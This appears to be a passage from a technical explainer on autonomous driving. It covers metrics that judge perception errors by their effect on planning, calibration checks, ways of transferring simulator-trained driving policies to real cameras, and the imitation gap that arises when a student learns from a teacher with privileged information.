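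Two detectors could each find 19 of the 20 cars with no false detections, giving both a precision of 100%, a recall of 95% and an average precision of 0.95. If one always misses a parked car 50 metres behind and the other always misses a stopped car 15 metres directly ahead, a self-driving car travelling at 10 metres per second will crash when it uses the second detector.

The nuScenes Detection Score, or NDS, gives half its weight to mAP and half to the accuracy of the matched boxes in position, size, heading, speed and attributes. It would not distinguish between these two detectors either, because it does not depend on where the missed car was.

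### Comparing the plans

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, let a planner decide which errors matter. They trained a network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given the map and the objects around it. Its output is a probability for each 30-centimetre cell of a grid. They run it once on the true objects, o\*, and once on the detected objects, ô, and add up the differences:

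PKL = Σ_Δ D( p(x_{t+Δ} | o\*) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | ô) )

Here x_{t+Δ} is the car's position after a delay Δ, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) under the first distribution, p. A perfect detector scores 0, and larger values are worse.

Suppose the car can be in only two positions at some moment, further along the road or stopped. Given the true objects, the planner assigns these probabilities of 90% and 10%. A phantom car directly ahead reverses the probabilities, and the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. A phantom behind the car might change them only to 89% and 11%, and the divergence would be about 0.0005. In the worst real case that Philion and colleagues found, a leading detector also placed a phantom just in front of the car. This made the truck ahead appear to be reversing, and the planner expected to stop instead of driving on.

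In a comparison of PKL with human judgement, crowd workers saw pairs of detection errors in 75 scenes and judged which error was more dangerous. The pairs were chosen because PKL and NDS disagreed on them. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. However, the errors were artificial, and some workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

### Putting a price on an error

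A large change of plan isn't always a costly one. A car that swerves widely around a phantom traffic cone has changed its plan a lot and lost a few seconds. A car that moves over slightly and clips a real cone has changed its plan very little. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, therefore measure the effect of an error on the planner's own valuation of its options. Let a\* be the best action given the true state, and let V be the expected value that the planner assigns to an action. The score is

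min over a of { [V_detected(a\*) − V_detected(a)] − [V_true(a\*) − V_true(a)] }

Each square bracket measures the planner's preference for a\* over an alternative a. The score is how much the error reduces that preference in the worst case, so 0 means no harm.

In their worked example, a car 2 metres wide drives down the middle of a 6-metre road. A cone stands between 2 and 3 metres left of centre, out of the car's way, but the perception module places it between 0 and 1 metre left. Hitting a cone has a value of −10, and braking hard −5.

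| Position of the cone | Value of driving on | Value of braking | Preference for driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Detected | −10 | −5 | −5 |

The score is −5 − 5 = −10. If the module had placed the cone between 2 and 3 metres *right* of centre, the position error would have been 5 metres instead of 2, but the score would have been 0. An error affects the score only to the extent that it changes the comparison between actions.

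Li and Yang, who work at the self-driving company QCraft, then asked ten drivers to judge 258 pairs of real perception errors on which the metrics disagreed. The drivers sided with the new score over NDS in 82% of cases and over PKL in 61%. Li and Yang also scored a detector throughout 15 rounds of training. NDS tended to keep rising, but neither planner-based score improved much after the seventh round. Much of the later training apparently went toward detecting objects that made little difference to the planner.

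### Measuring the braking an error would require

Other scores use physics in place of a planner. For a missed object, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate the hardest braking that would have been needed at any moment during the miss. For a stationary object at distance R, a car at speed v with reaction time t needs a deceleration of

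v² / (2(R − vt))

At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 3 metres before it starts braking. To avoid the stopped car 15 metres ahead, it must then brake at 100 / (2 × 12), or about 4.2 m/s², just above the threshold of 4 m/s² for a critical miss. The parked car behind requires no braking. A phantom is scored by multiplying the average braking it would provoke by how long it lasts. One phantom about 20 metres ahead lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second.

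Scoring errors by their effect on decisions can reverse a comparison based on error counts. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantom cars lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking in total. Across all the systems tested, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds. Many of the errors above the thresholds are still false alarms, because the calculation does not account for lanes. About 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were not in the self-driving car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find cases to examine, but not as a replacement for closed-loop tests.

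The direction of a position error matters as well. A box placed a metre too far away leaves the back of the car in front sticking out into apparently free space, while a box a metre too near only makes the policy cautious. Standard scores penalise both equally. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, give more weight to the near side of each object. A point on it counts in proportion to

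(distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

With α = 2 and a centre 10 metres away, a point at 8 metres has a weight of 1.56 and a point at 12 metres has a weight of 0.69. The team added this measure to the training of SparseDrive, a network with jointly trained perception and planning. On nuScenes, collisions in the planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. NDS, an ordinary accuracy score, also fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so anyone choosing by NDS alone would have rejected the safer version.

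Such rules can also exclude objects that matter. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes planning-aware average precision, which leaves occluded objects out of the evaluation. Depending on how strictly engineers apply the filter, missing a pedestrian whose feet are visible under a van might not lower a detector's score.

### Whether the scores predict driving

Driving results are stronger evidence than human opinions about which errors are dangerous. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) connected 16 lidar detectors to the same planner, drove each along 36 busy routes in the CARLA simulator, and calculated how strongly each score correlated with the driving results. Its two planner-based scores measured how far the planned path moved when detected objects replaced true ones, either on average or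 at its end point.

| Score | Correlation with CARLA driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average shift in planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Shift in its end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The ordinary scores did better than the planner-based ones. This is the strongest evidence against judging detectors through a planner alone, but it isn't decisive. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL, and a shift in metres doesn't reflect the shift's consequences, as Li and Yang objected. With 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.6 to 0.95, so the differences in the first column could easily be chance, though the gap for collisions is wider. Half of the detectors were versions saved midway through training. Weak detectors tend to make more errors of every kind, so almost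 any sensible score will rank them below good ones, but choosing between two good detectors with different weaknesses is harder.

Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, but lowered its correlation with the overall driving score, which also rewards finishing the route. In an earlier simulation study, Liao and colleagues modified NDS to also measure whether each box covers the near side of its object. This version had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for plain NDS and 0.699 for mAP. Both results suggest that a simple correction for position provides much of the benefit of using a planner to score perception, at least for collisions.

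The ordinary scores are also faster to compute. In Schreier and colleagues' setup, computing them took about four minutes for each detector, while the driving test took three days.

### One score for each planner

A planner-based score is valid only for the planner used to compute it. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 16-second closed-loop tests with two planners, the rule-based PDM-Closed and the trained network Diffusion Planner. They fed both planners the output of three detectors, each before and after adaptation to a new car's cameras.

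| Input to the planner | mAP for vehicles | Success with PDM-Closed | Success with Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | – | 89.7% | 56.8% |
| Detector A, original | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| Detector A, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| Detector B, original | 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Detector B, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Detector C, original | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
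| Detector C, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |

Among the detectors, adapted C was best for PDM-Closed and adapted A for Diffusion Planner. Diffusion Planner did worse with the true objects than with four of the six detector outputs, so a developer who tuned perception to suit Diffusion Planner could preserve errors that happen to offset the planner's own. Some of the gaps are only a point or two and may be noise, but PDM-Closed scored 7 points higher with the true objects than with the best detector, an advantage Diffusion Planner did not show.

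Scoring perception by its effect on a planner can also hide errors that the planner ignores. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that PKL barely penalises phantom pedestrians on the pavement when the car is waiting at a light, although a robotaxi needs to know who is standing there. The Tartu self-play policy described earlier receives no object categories, so scoring through that policy would not penalise a module that labelled every pedestrian as a post. If the developers later added categories to the policy's inputs, the same module would become dangerous.

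Driving style has a similar effect. Li and Yang removed a stationary obstacle from the input of a car travelling at 14 metres per second. For a comfort-oriented planner that needed about 30 metres to stop, the worst place to miss the obstacle was 30 metres ahead, because the car would have hit a closer obstacle even with perfect perception. A planner that braked harder could stop in about 20 metres, so detecting the obstacle at 25 metres would still have been useful.

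In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021), Ivanovic and Pavone argue that a metric should reflect the planning task without relying on a specific planner. The braking formula and the near-side weighting meet that condition, but their designers had to decide in advance what matters. A team that has already chosen its policy would do better to score perception with that policy and recalculate whenever the policy changes. It should also keep an ordinary score to catch errors that don't affect the current policy's decisions.

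### Checking the reported probabilities

The example of the pedestrian at the kerb showed that a policy needs probabilities as well as a best guess. Average precision doesn't test whether those probabilities are accurate. It uses only the order of the confidence scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. PKL doesn't test them either, because its planner receives each detected box as present, with no probability attached.

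Probabilities are *calibrated* if events to which the module assigns a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. To check this, engineers group past cases by the reported probability and count what happened. The figures below are invented, for pedestrians standing at the kerb:

| Reported chance of stepping out | Encounters | Expected to step out | Stepped out | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50,000 | 100 | 300 | 0.6% |
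| 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 110 | 2.2% |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 95 | 19% |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 70 | 70% |

The average gap between the reported and actual rates, weighted by the number of encounters, is only 0.4 percentage points. The largest gap, in the bottom row, is harmless because the car should brake at either 70% or 80%. The smaller gap in the top row is dangerous because the actual rate is above the 0.5% braking threshold from the earlier example, but the module reports 0.2%. The policy therefore drives on, for an average loss of 6, compared with 5 for braking.

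Chance could explain the differences in the middle rows. The top row also shows why the check needs so much data. At a rate of 0.2%, engineers need 50,000 encounters to expect 100 events, and ten images of the same pedestrian count as one encounter. Engineers can correct the module by replacing each reported value with the rate they observed, then testing the correction on new recordings. They should repeat the check separately for night, rain and long distances, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. Position estimates need checking too. For example, the true distance to a van should fall inside the module's 90% range nine times in ten.

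Poor calibration also distorts comparisons between detectors. Kaul and colleagues kept every detection with a confidence above 0.1. They note that this cutoff gave each detector a different balance of missed objects and false detections, because the detectors' confidence scores were not comparable.

Good calibration isn't enough, though. In the earlier example of feet visible under a van, a module that reported the overall risk of 0.4% on every drive would be perfectly calibrated but would never warn the policy about anyone.

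### Identity, age and blind areas

The interface should also show which detections belong to the same object over time. Average precision scores each image separately, so it doesn't penalize software that gives the same pedestrian a new identity from one image to the next. The policy may then lose her speed and direction, as happened to the software in the fatal Tempe crash of 2018. In Schreier and colleagues' system, the planner received an object only after the software had tracked it for four consecutive frames, so a broken track could remove a visible car from the planner's input.

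Each estimate needs a timestamp showing when its measurement was taken, so that the policy can allow for how far the car has moved since. Wrong timestamps also distort speed estimates. When Zhu and colleagues gave one detector images taken half a second apart but labelled as a tenth of a second apart, it estimated a median speed of 1.9 metres per second for parked vehicles. A policy could easily conclude from such an estimate that a parked van was pulling out.

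Finally, "no pedestrians" can mean that the module looked and found nobody, or that it couldn't look. A policy can help to identify the blind areas that matter. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, insert a hypothetical object at each point around the car and test whether the planner's action changes:

sensitive area = { x : π(S with an object at x) ≠ π(S) }

One system first detects objects in a low-resolution image, then re-examines at high resolution only the sensitive area and the detections that the current action depends on. In about 98% of frames, the planner made the same decision as it did with the full high-resolution image, with the system processing roughly a quarter of the pixels. The sensitive area changes with the car's speed and path, and it disappears once the car is braking as hard as it can.

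The same test applies to areas that higher resolution can't reveal, such as the road behind a parked van. If adding a pedestrian there would change the action from driving on to braking, the perception module needs to report that strip of road as unseen, not empty.

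## Connecting a trained policy to real sensors

A policy trained on the true state in a simulator needs another source of information outside it. Engineers can put a perception module in front of the policy, forming a cascade, and train the policy in advance to tolerate the module's errors. They can train a second network to copy the policy's actions from camera images. Or they can keep most of the policy and train a new image encoder to produce the numbers that the policy computes internally from the true state.

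### Training the policy on realistic errors

OpenAI's robot hand is the best-known early cascade of this kind. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy entirely in simulation to make a five-fingered hand with 24 joints turn a block in its palm to a requested orientation. Each time the block reached the target, the software set a new one, until the hand dropped the block. About 12 times a second, the policy received 22 numbers giving the positions of the five fingertips, the position of the block and the rotation still needed. The team accidentally left out the block's current orientation, but this made little difference.

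The team chose the inputs partly by how well they could simulate the errors in them. They did not use the touch sensors in the hand's fingertips, because the readings also depend on air pressure and temperature. They added two kinds of random error to the remaining inputs, one that stayed fixed for a whole attempt and one that changed at every step. They also froze simulated tracking markers from time to time, because the laboratory's motion-capture system sometimes lost sight of a real one.

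A fixed error and a changing error cause different problems. *Dex-X* (2026), a recent system for robot hands, trains its policy on position estimates of roughly this form:

estimated position = true position two steps ago + b + n

Here b is an offset of up to 5 centimetres along each axis, fixed for the attempt, and n is jitter that varies independently from reading to reading, with a standard deviation of 8 millimetres. The estimate is also missing on 2% of steps. If the object lies still, averaging 16 readings reduces the jitter from 8 millimetres to 2 but does not reduce the offset. The policy has to find a grip that works for any offset in the range, or infer the offset from what happens when the fingers make contact. Andrychowicz and colleagues similarly gave their policy a memory so that it could adapt during an attempt to fixed properties such as the block's weight.

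For the camera version of the hand, the team trained a separate network to estimate the block's position and orientation from three cameras. They ran the policy in simulation to collect a million states, and rendered each one with random lighting, textures and camera positions. On real images, the network's estimates were off by about 9 millimetres and 5 degrees on average. With these estimates, the hand averaged about 15 rotations in a row, compared with about 19 when motion capture tracked the block. A policy trained without the added observation errors averaged about 6 with the cameras. Results varied widely between attempts, and the camera version still used motion capture to track the fingertips.

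In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) measured their drone's position errors instead of guessing their size. The drone, Swift, estimated its position from an onboard camera and motion sensors, and corrected the estimate when a network detected a racing gate. The team flew it on the real track while motion capture recorded its true position. They then fitted a statistical model to the difference between the estimated and true positions, added it to the simulator, and trained the policy further. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. The correction was specific to one drone and one track, so it suits racing better than city driving. In April 2025, a Delft University of Technology drone with a single forward-facing camera beat former world champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

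Both methods treat perception error as independent of the policy's actions, but those actions can make the state harder to estimate. *Estimator-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Robust Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation* (2023) describes a robot hand that reorients objects by touch alone. The group's earlier system combined a learned estimator with a policy in a modular design. Many ways of turning an object work well in simulation when the policy knows the true pose, but they give the fingers too little contact to track the object by touch. The group therefore connected the estimator to the policy during training, so that the policy learned movements that kept the estimate accurate. A car has a similar problem when it follows a lorry so closely that it can't see the road ahead. Adding random errors in training would not teach the car to stay further back, because the errors would be the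 same size at every distance.

### Copying the teacher's actions

A student network can learn to choose the teacher's actions directly from sensor data, without first reconstructing the state as a cascade must. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) established this method for city driving. The teacher "cheats" by driving from an exact overhead map of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, which the CARLA simulator supplies. The student receives the image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed, and a command such as "turn left". Both networks output points for the car to drive through, and a simple controller follows them.

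The teacher learned to imitate CARLA's autopilot from 157,000 recorded frames, about four hours of driving. During training, the team rotated the map by up to 5 degrees, shifted it by up to a metre, and adjusted the path to match, so the teacher practised returning to its lane. The student then learned by imitating the teacher.

One reason two rounds of imitation work better than one is that the teacher learns from a compact map and does not have to interpret images at the same time. The teacher can also give the student more training data than the autopilot's recordings can. If the autopilot turned left at a junction, the recording contains only a left turn. The teacher can compute a path for each of the four possible commands, and the student can learn all of them from the same image. The teacher can also compute a path from positions that the autopilot never reached.

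Chen and colleagues used this last ability to deal with covariate shift, through an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell had published in 2011. It repeats four steps:

1. The student drives in the simulator and makes mistakes.
2. The software saves the observation and the true state at each moment.
3. The teacher computes an action for every saved state.
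4. Training adjusts the student to choose those actions from the observations.

In symbols, training minimises

E[ ℓ( π_student(o), π_teacher(s) ) ], averaged over the states s that the student reaches

Ordinary behaviour cloning has the same form, but it averages over the states the expert reached. If the student drifts 20 centimetres towards a parked van, DAgger adds that position to the training data, along with the teacher's route back to the middle of the lane. The student therefore learns to recover before its errors add up. Human drivers could also label such situations, but they would have to label thousands of them.

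The student was the first system to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark. That benchmark did not count collisions or running red lights as failures, and its time limits assumed an average speed of only 10 km/h. On NoCrash, a stricter benchmark that counts collisions as failures, the student beat the previous best result in dense traffic by 18 percentage points.

It did badly on a later CARLA leaderboard with longer routes and staged hazards, such as pedestrians who suddenly cross the road. *Learning from All Vehicles* (Chen and Krähenbühl, 2022) reports its driving score as 8.94 out of 100, with 17.5% of the route completed. The successor introduced in that paper scored 61.85 and completed 94.5%. It learned from the paths of all the vehicles near the car, and it had lidar and several cameras. Chen and Krähenbühl first trained its perception separately to detect road users and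 lane markings, then trained a planner to learn from a teacher that had used the true positions. In a smaller test on four routes, this staged training scored 45.2, compared with 28.4 when perception and planning were trained at the same time and 8.5 without the perception training.

Both of these teachers learned from recorded driving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (June 2026), by Luke Rowe and colleagues, instead starts with a self-play teacher modelled on Gigaflow, which has 2.7 million parameters and drives from lists of objects, lanes and traffic lights. For the student, the team built a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws the view from each vehicle with road users as plain boxes, lanes as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. Gigapixel can run about 50,000 vehicle steps per second on one graphics processor.

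During training, the student drives every vehicle in the scene, so each vehicle contributes training examples. To label a situation, the software copies the simulation and lets the teacher drive all the vehicles in the copy for four seconds. Each vehicle's path becomes the student's target in the original simulation. The software discards paths that involve a collision or leave the road. At the start of training, though, the teacher does all the driving, because a scene full of untrained students would be chaotic. The teacher's share falls steadily to zero over the first 125 million steps.

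Rowe and colleagues also tried training a small image network by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. The version that copied the teacher reached a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps. This comparison excludes the teacher's own 25 billion steps, but each of those needs much less computation because it involves no images and a much smaller network.

The student can only drive from Gigapixel's drawings, so the team adapted it to photographs. They took about 100,000 real camera images, drew the matching Gigapixel view for each, and froze the half of the student that plans the path. They then trained the perception half until the student produced the same features and path from the photograph as from the drawing. The table shows how a version that outputs a single path scored, from 0 to 100, on HUGSIM, the simulator built from recordings of real streets.

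| How the student trained | How the team adapted it | HUGSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger, student drives all vehicles | Match features and paths, planning half frozen | 33.2 |
| DAgger, student drives one vehicle | The same | 30.1 |
| Behaviour cloning of the teacher | The same | 18.6 |
| DAgger, student drives all vehicles | Match paths only, planning half frozen | 18.5 |
| DAgger, student drives all vehicles | Match paths only, planning half also trained | 15.8 |

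Most of the benefit in simulation came from labelling the student's own mistakes, and controlling all the vehicles added a little more. The adaptation method mattered just as much. Matching only the paths lowered performance by almost 15 points, so the student's actions alone were too weak a signal for training the new perception half.

A larger self-play version, which chooses among 64 candidate paths, scored 38.5, while the same network trained on human driving scored 35.7. The self-play version scored lower on the easiest scenarios (67.4 against 73.3) and on the hardest (21.6 against 32.5), in which other vehicles try to hit the car. Rowe and colleagues found that in the hardest scenarios the network trained on human driving tended to drive fast and sometimes escaped, while the self-play version gave way and got stuck. Over the whole benchmark, the self-play version was moving at an average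 of 2.0 metres per second when it collided, compared with 5.3 for the network trained on human driving.

### Matching the teacher's internal features

Gigapixel's student is a new driving network that runs without the teacher after training. Other systems keep the teacher's driving network and attach new perception to it. *DriveAdapter* (Jia et al., 2023) freezes a policy that has learned to drive from a perfect overhead map. Errors in a predicted map made the frozen policy drive badly, so *DriveAdapter* adds small trainable networks, called adapters, which correct the policy's internal features towards the values it would compute from the true map.

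Xiong and colleagues went further with TerraTransfer (June 2026), which never predicts a map or an object list. Its teacher learned by self-play and, like the TerraTransfer++ policy described earlier, keeps only the largest value of each feature across all objects. Suppose there are two features and three nearby vehicles:

- a parked van: (0.9, 0.2)
- an oncoming car: (0.4, 0.7)
- a car parked further away: (0.3, 0.1)

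The teacher keeps (0.9, 0.7). Without the third vehicle, it would keep the same two numbers and choose the same action. A perception module in a cascade would still have to find that vehicle and estimate its position and size. Xiong and colleagues rejected a cascade because it solves a harder problem than the policy requires. Their image encoder predicts the numbers that the teacher keeps, 64 for the road and 64 for other road users, and the rest of the teacher's network chooses the action from them.

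Two losses train the encoder on pairs of a camera image and the true state of the same scene. The *action loss* compares the probabilities that teacher and student assign to the 12 possible actions:

L_action = Σₐ π_T(a) × log( π_T(a) / π_S(a) )

If the teacher assigns a 55% probability to braking gently and 45% to holding its speed, the student has to learn that the choice is close. Copying only the most likely action would teach it to brake gently every time.

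The *structural loss* compares scenes with one another. For every pair of scenes i and j in a batch of B, the software computes how similar their features are, on a scale from −1 to 1. It does this once with the teacher's features and once with the student's:

L_structure = (1/B²) × Σ (similarity_S(i, j) − similarity_T(i, j))²

If the teacher's features are almost the same for a van 30 metres ahead and a van 32 metres ahead, but very different for an empty road, the student's features should show the same pattern. The loss compares only the main directions in which the teacher's features vary. These directions, 9 of 64 for the road and 13 of 64 for other road users, account for 80% of the variation in each. Much of the rest is noise that an image encoder could not predict. Xiong and colleagues computed this loss separately for the road and for other road users, added the two, and gave the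 total half the weight of the action loss.

Neither loss is enough alone. The car might brake equally hard for a red light and for a pedestrian, so matching actions does not force the encoder to distinguish them. Matching similarities does not fix the features themselves, because rotating them all together would leave every similarity unchanged but give the teacher's network inputs it could not process correctly. HUGSIM scores, which range from 0 to 1, were 0.319 with the action loss alone, 0.307 with the structural loss alone, and 0.490 with both. The student trained on the action loss alone drove much worse than the combined version even though it matched the teacher's actions more closely, with a loss of 0.006 compared with 0.031. This is another case where agreement on recorded scenes was a poor guide to driving performance.

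The team trained the encoder on 1.83 million pairs, about 51 hours of recordings from the nuPlan dataset. The losses did not use the recorded human paths. They tested the student on 88 HUGSIM scenarios built from a different dataset, nuScenes. The best published baseline was ECO, a system that first learned by imitating human driving.

| Difficulty | Camera student | Teacher with true state | ECO |
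|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.769 | 0.780 | 0.764 |
| Medium | 0.501 | 0.497 | 0.416 |
| Hard | 0.560 | 0.639 | 0.405 |
| Extreme | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.255 |
| All | 0.490 | 0.520 | 0.452 |

The student kept most of the teacher's ability, but its lead over ECO is less certain. It scored 0.461 when the team trained it on 60% of the pairs and 0.445 when they trained it on 80%. More data should not make a student worse, so differences of a few hundredths may be partly chance.

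The scoring also differs from the standard benchmark's. HUGSIM calculates comfort and time to collision from a planned path, but this student outputs only one action at a time, so Xiong and colleagues calculated both from the path the car drove. They also replaced the measure of route completion, according to their appendix. The figures cannot be compared with Gigapixel's, which cover more scenarios. The two papers also rank the same baselines differently. UniAD beats a network called LTF by 32.7 to 23.7 in Gigapixel's results, but loses to it by 0.224 to 0.360 in TerraTransfer's.

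The low score on extreme scenarios comes mainly from the teacher, which completed only 24% of the route on average. Other vehicles in these scenarios drive at the car, some after passing through each other. Teacher and student both wait for them and make little progress. In TerraTransfer++ (October 2026), Xiong and colleagues tested a policy that accelerates straight ahead without reacting to anything. It scored 0.227 on the extreme scenarios, higher than the new teacher (0.158) and the new student (0.162). A low score on these scenarios is therefore weak evidence of bad driving, but it doesn't show that the student can handle an aggressive driver either.

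### A direct comparison with a cascade

TerraTransfer++ also compares several camera systems trained on the same 1.83 million nuPlan frames with the same computing budget. The cascade used a detector called SparseDrive to produce object lists for the frozen teacher. The scores are for the 88 nuScenes scenarios.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the recorded human driving | 0.206 |
| Cascade | 0.361 |
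| Matched features and actions | 0.574 |
| Teacher with true state | 0.647 |

The cascade lost by a wide margin, but its policy had trained only on clean states. OpenAI's hand also did far worse with cameras when its policy had trained without observation errors. The test shows that engineers can't simply connect a detector to a policy trained without detection errors. It doesn't show how well a cascade would do if its policy had trained on SparseDrive's measured errors, as Swift's policy trained on the measured errors of Swift's own perception system. The imitation result looks weak too, since LTF, which also learned from human driving, scored 0.404 on the same scenarios.

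Xiong and colleagues then measured what caused the remaining drop in score. They trained a new encoder with the same two losses but gave it the true state instead of images, and it scored 0.645. The training losses therefore accounted for only 0.002 of the drop. The other 0.071 came from using images, including the difference in appearance between nuPlan's photographs and HUGSIM's reconstructions. Adding 300,000 HUGSIM images to the training data raised the camera student's score from 0.574 to 0.636. However, the team had rendered those images from the test scenes, covering about a tenth of the total route length, so 0.574 is the better guide to performance in a new place.

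With the added images, the student scored 0.548 over all 436 HUGSIM scenarios, compared with 0.562 for the teacher and 0.428 for ECO. On the 345 scenarios that Rowe and colleagues had used, with HUGSIM's standard scoring, it scored 0.518 and Gigapixel scored 0.385. This comparison is fairer than one between the published figures, but it still favours TerraTransfer++, partly because Gigapixel had not trained on images from the test scenes. The standard scoring also needs a planned path, so Xiong and colleagues supplied an artificial one in which the car takes its next action and then brakes gently to a stop. That path always meets the comfort limits, while Gigapixel's score depends on the paths it actually planned.

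The successor also has a version that plans paths. The team recorded where the self-play teacher went over the next eight seconds in 600 million situations, and trained a second teacher to output such paths. For each scene used to train a camera student, the second teacher generated 16 paths, and the software chose the best one using the true positions of other road users. The student learned to output the chosen path directly, so it doesn't need this selection step on the road. It scored 59.4 on the hard split of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans, ahead of 57.1 for the best earlier camera system.

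### Data needs and inspection

| Approach | Data needed | What engineers can read while the system runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Labelled sensor data and measurements of the perception module's errors | The full estimated state, and the action |
| Copied actions | A simulator that supplies both the true state and the sensor view wherever the student goes | The action or planned path |
| Matched features | Fixed pairs of sensor data and true states | The action probabilities or planned path |

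Copying actions with DAgger has the most demanding data requirement, because the student's mistakes lead to views that aren't in any recording. CARLA can render these views, but its images don't look like photographs. Gigapixel avoids this problem by using DAgger only with drawings, and using fixed pairs for the photographs.

Matching features works with ordinary recordings, even if the driving in them is poor. Xiong and colleagues replaced the nuPlan recordings with the same number of images from a car that chose its actions at random. The student scored 0.445, compared with 0.490 when trained on the nuPlan recordings. The random drives took place inside HUGSIM, so this student had the advantage of training on images in the style of the test. Each image must still be paired with a reliable true state, which means boxes around road users and a map of the lanes. Rowe and colleagues note that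 such pairs are harder to get from raw sensor recordings alone. The student also can't learn from these pairs about anything missing from the teacher's state, such as brake lights, and the teacher may react to people hidden from the camera.

Only the cascade produces a readable state by default. If the car fails to slow for a parked van, engineers can check whether the van was in the object list, or correct the list and rerun the policy to see whether the action changes. With matched features, they have a record of 128 numbers with no units. They could train another network to estimate the van's position from those numbers, but it could recover only what the teacher's features retain, and the teacher discards any object that doesn't supply the largest value of at least one feature. A better check is to compare the student's features with those the teacher computes from the true state, but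 this works only on labelled recordings because the true state isn't available on the road.

A student can also produce some readable outputs alongside its learned features. The car in *Learning from All Vehicles* detects nearby vehicles and predicts their paths while it drives, and its controller makes an emergency stop if one of those paths crosses the car's. An engineer can therefore check whether the car detected a particular vehicle. But the planner uses the learned features, not the list of detections, so a correct detection doesn't prove that the planner took that vehicle into account.

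## Removing the policy's reliance on what the sensors cannot see

When a student copies a teacher that acts on information the student's sensors cannot capture, it can learn a fault that more data will not remove. Suppose a car approaches the parked van at 10 metres per second. In the simulator, the teacher receives the position of every road user, including anyone behind the van. It brakes if a pedestrian is about to step out, and keeps its speed or accelerates if nobody is there. The student's camera shows the same van in both cases, so the training data pairs one image with two contradictory actions. Learning by Cheating, Gigapixel and TerraTransfer all use teachers that receive such information.

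### What the student learns

Let s₁ and s₂ be two states that produce the same observation o, and suppose that the teacher acts differently in them. The student has to respond to both in the same way. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that the response that best fits the training data is the teacher's average:

π_student(a | o) = E[ π_teacher(a | s) | o ]

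The average covers every state that could have produced o, weighted by how often each occurs in training.

In the earlier example, a hidden person stepped out on 40 of every 10,000 drives past parked vans. A collision counted as a loss of 1,000 and braking as a loss of 5. This version leaves out the visible feet and adds a third option, slowing to 5 metres per second, which has a loss of 1 and lets the car stop in time if someone appears. The teacher brakes on the 40 dangerous drives and keeps its speed on the rest, for an average loss of 0.02. The student brakes on a random 0.4% of drives, and its average loss is about 4, the same as if it never braked. Slowing down every time would reduce the loss to 1. The student doesn't learn to do this because the teacher always knows whether anyone is there, so it never needs to slow down as a precaution.

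A student that outputs a target speed does no better. If training minimises squared error, the best fit is 0.996 × 10 + 0.004 × 0, or 9.96 metres per second.

The average also doesn't depend on how harmful a mistake would be. If the loss from a collision rose to a million, the teacher would still brake on the same 40 drives, and the student would still brake on 0.4% of all drives. A driver who knew the view was blocked would slow down further. The British Highway Code, under *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, advises driving slowly past parked vehicles, especially ice cream vans, because children may run out.

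*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls a teacher "impossibly good" when it has extra information and no student can match it without that information. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) measures the effect of learning from such a teacher in a small simulated world, where an agent has to get past a frozen lake with one patch of weak ice. The teacher knows where the patch is and avoids it while crossing the lake. The student also learns to cross, even though its image doesn't show the patch. It earns −26.6 points on average, whereas walking around the lake would earn 4.

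In a second world, the agent can press a button to find out which of the possible goals is safe. The teacher already knows, so it never presses the button. The student doesn't press it either, and earns −54 points instead of the 2 available. Similarly, a teacher in traffic that already knows what is behind the van never edges forward to see past it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes the general problem that a fully informed expert never demonstrates how to look for information.

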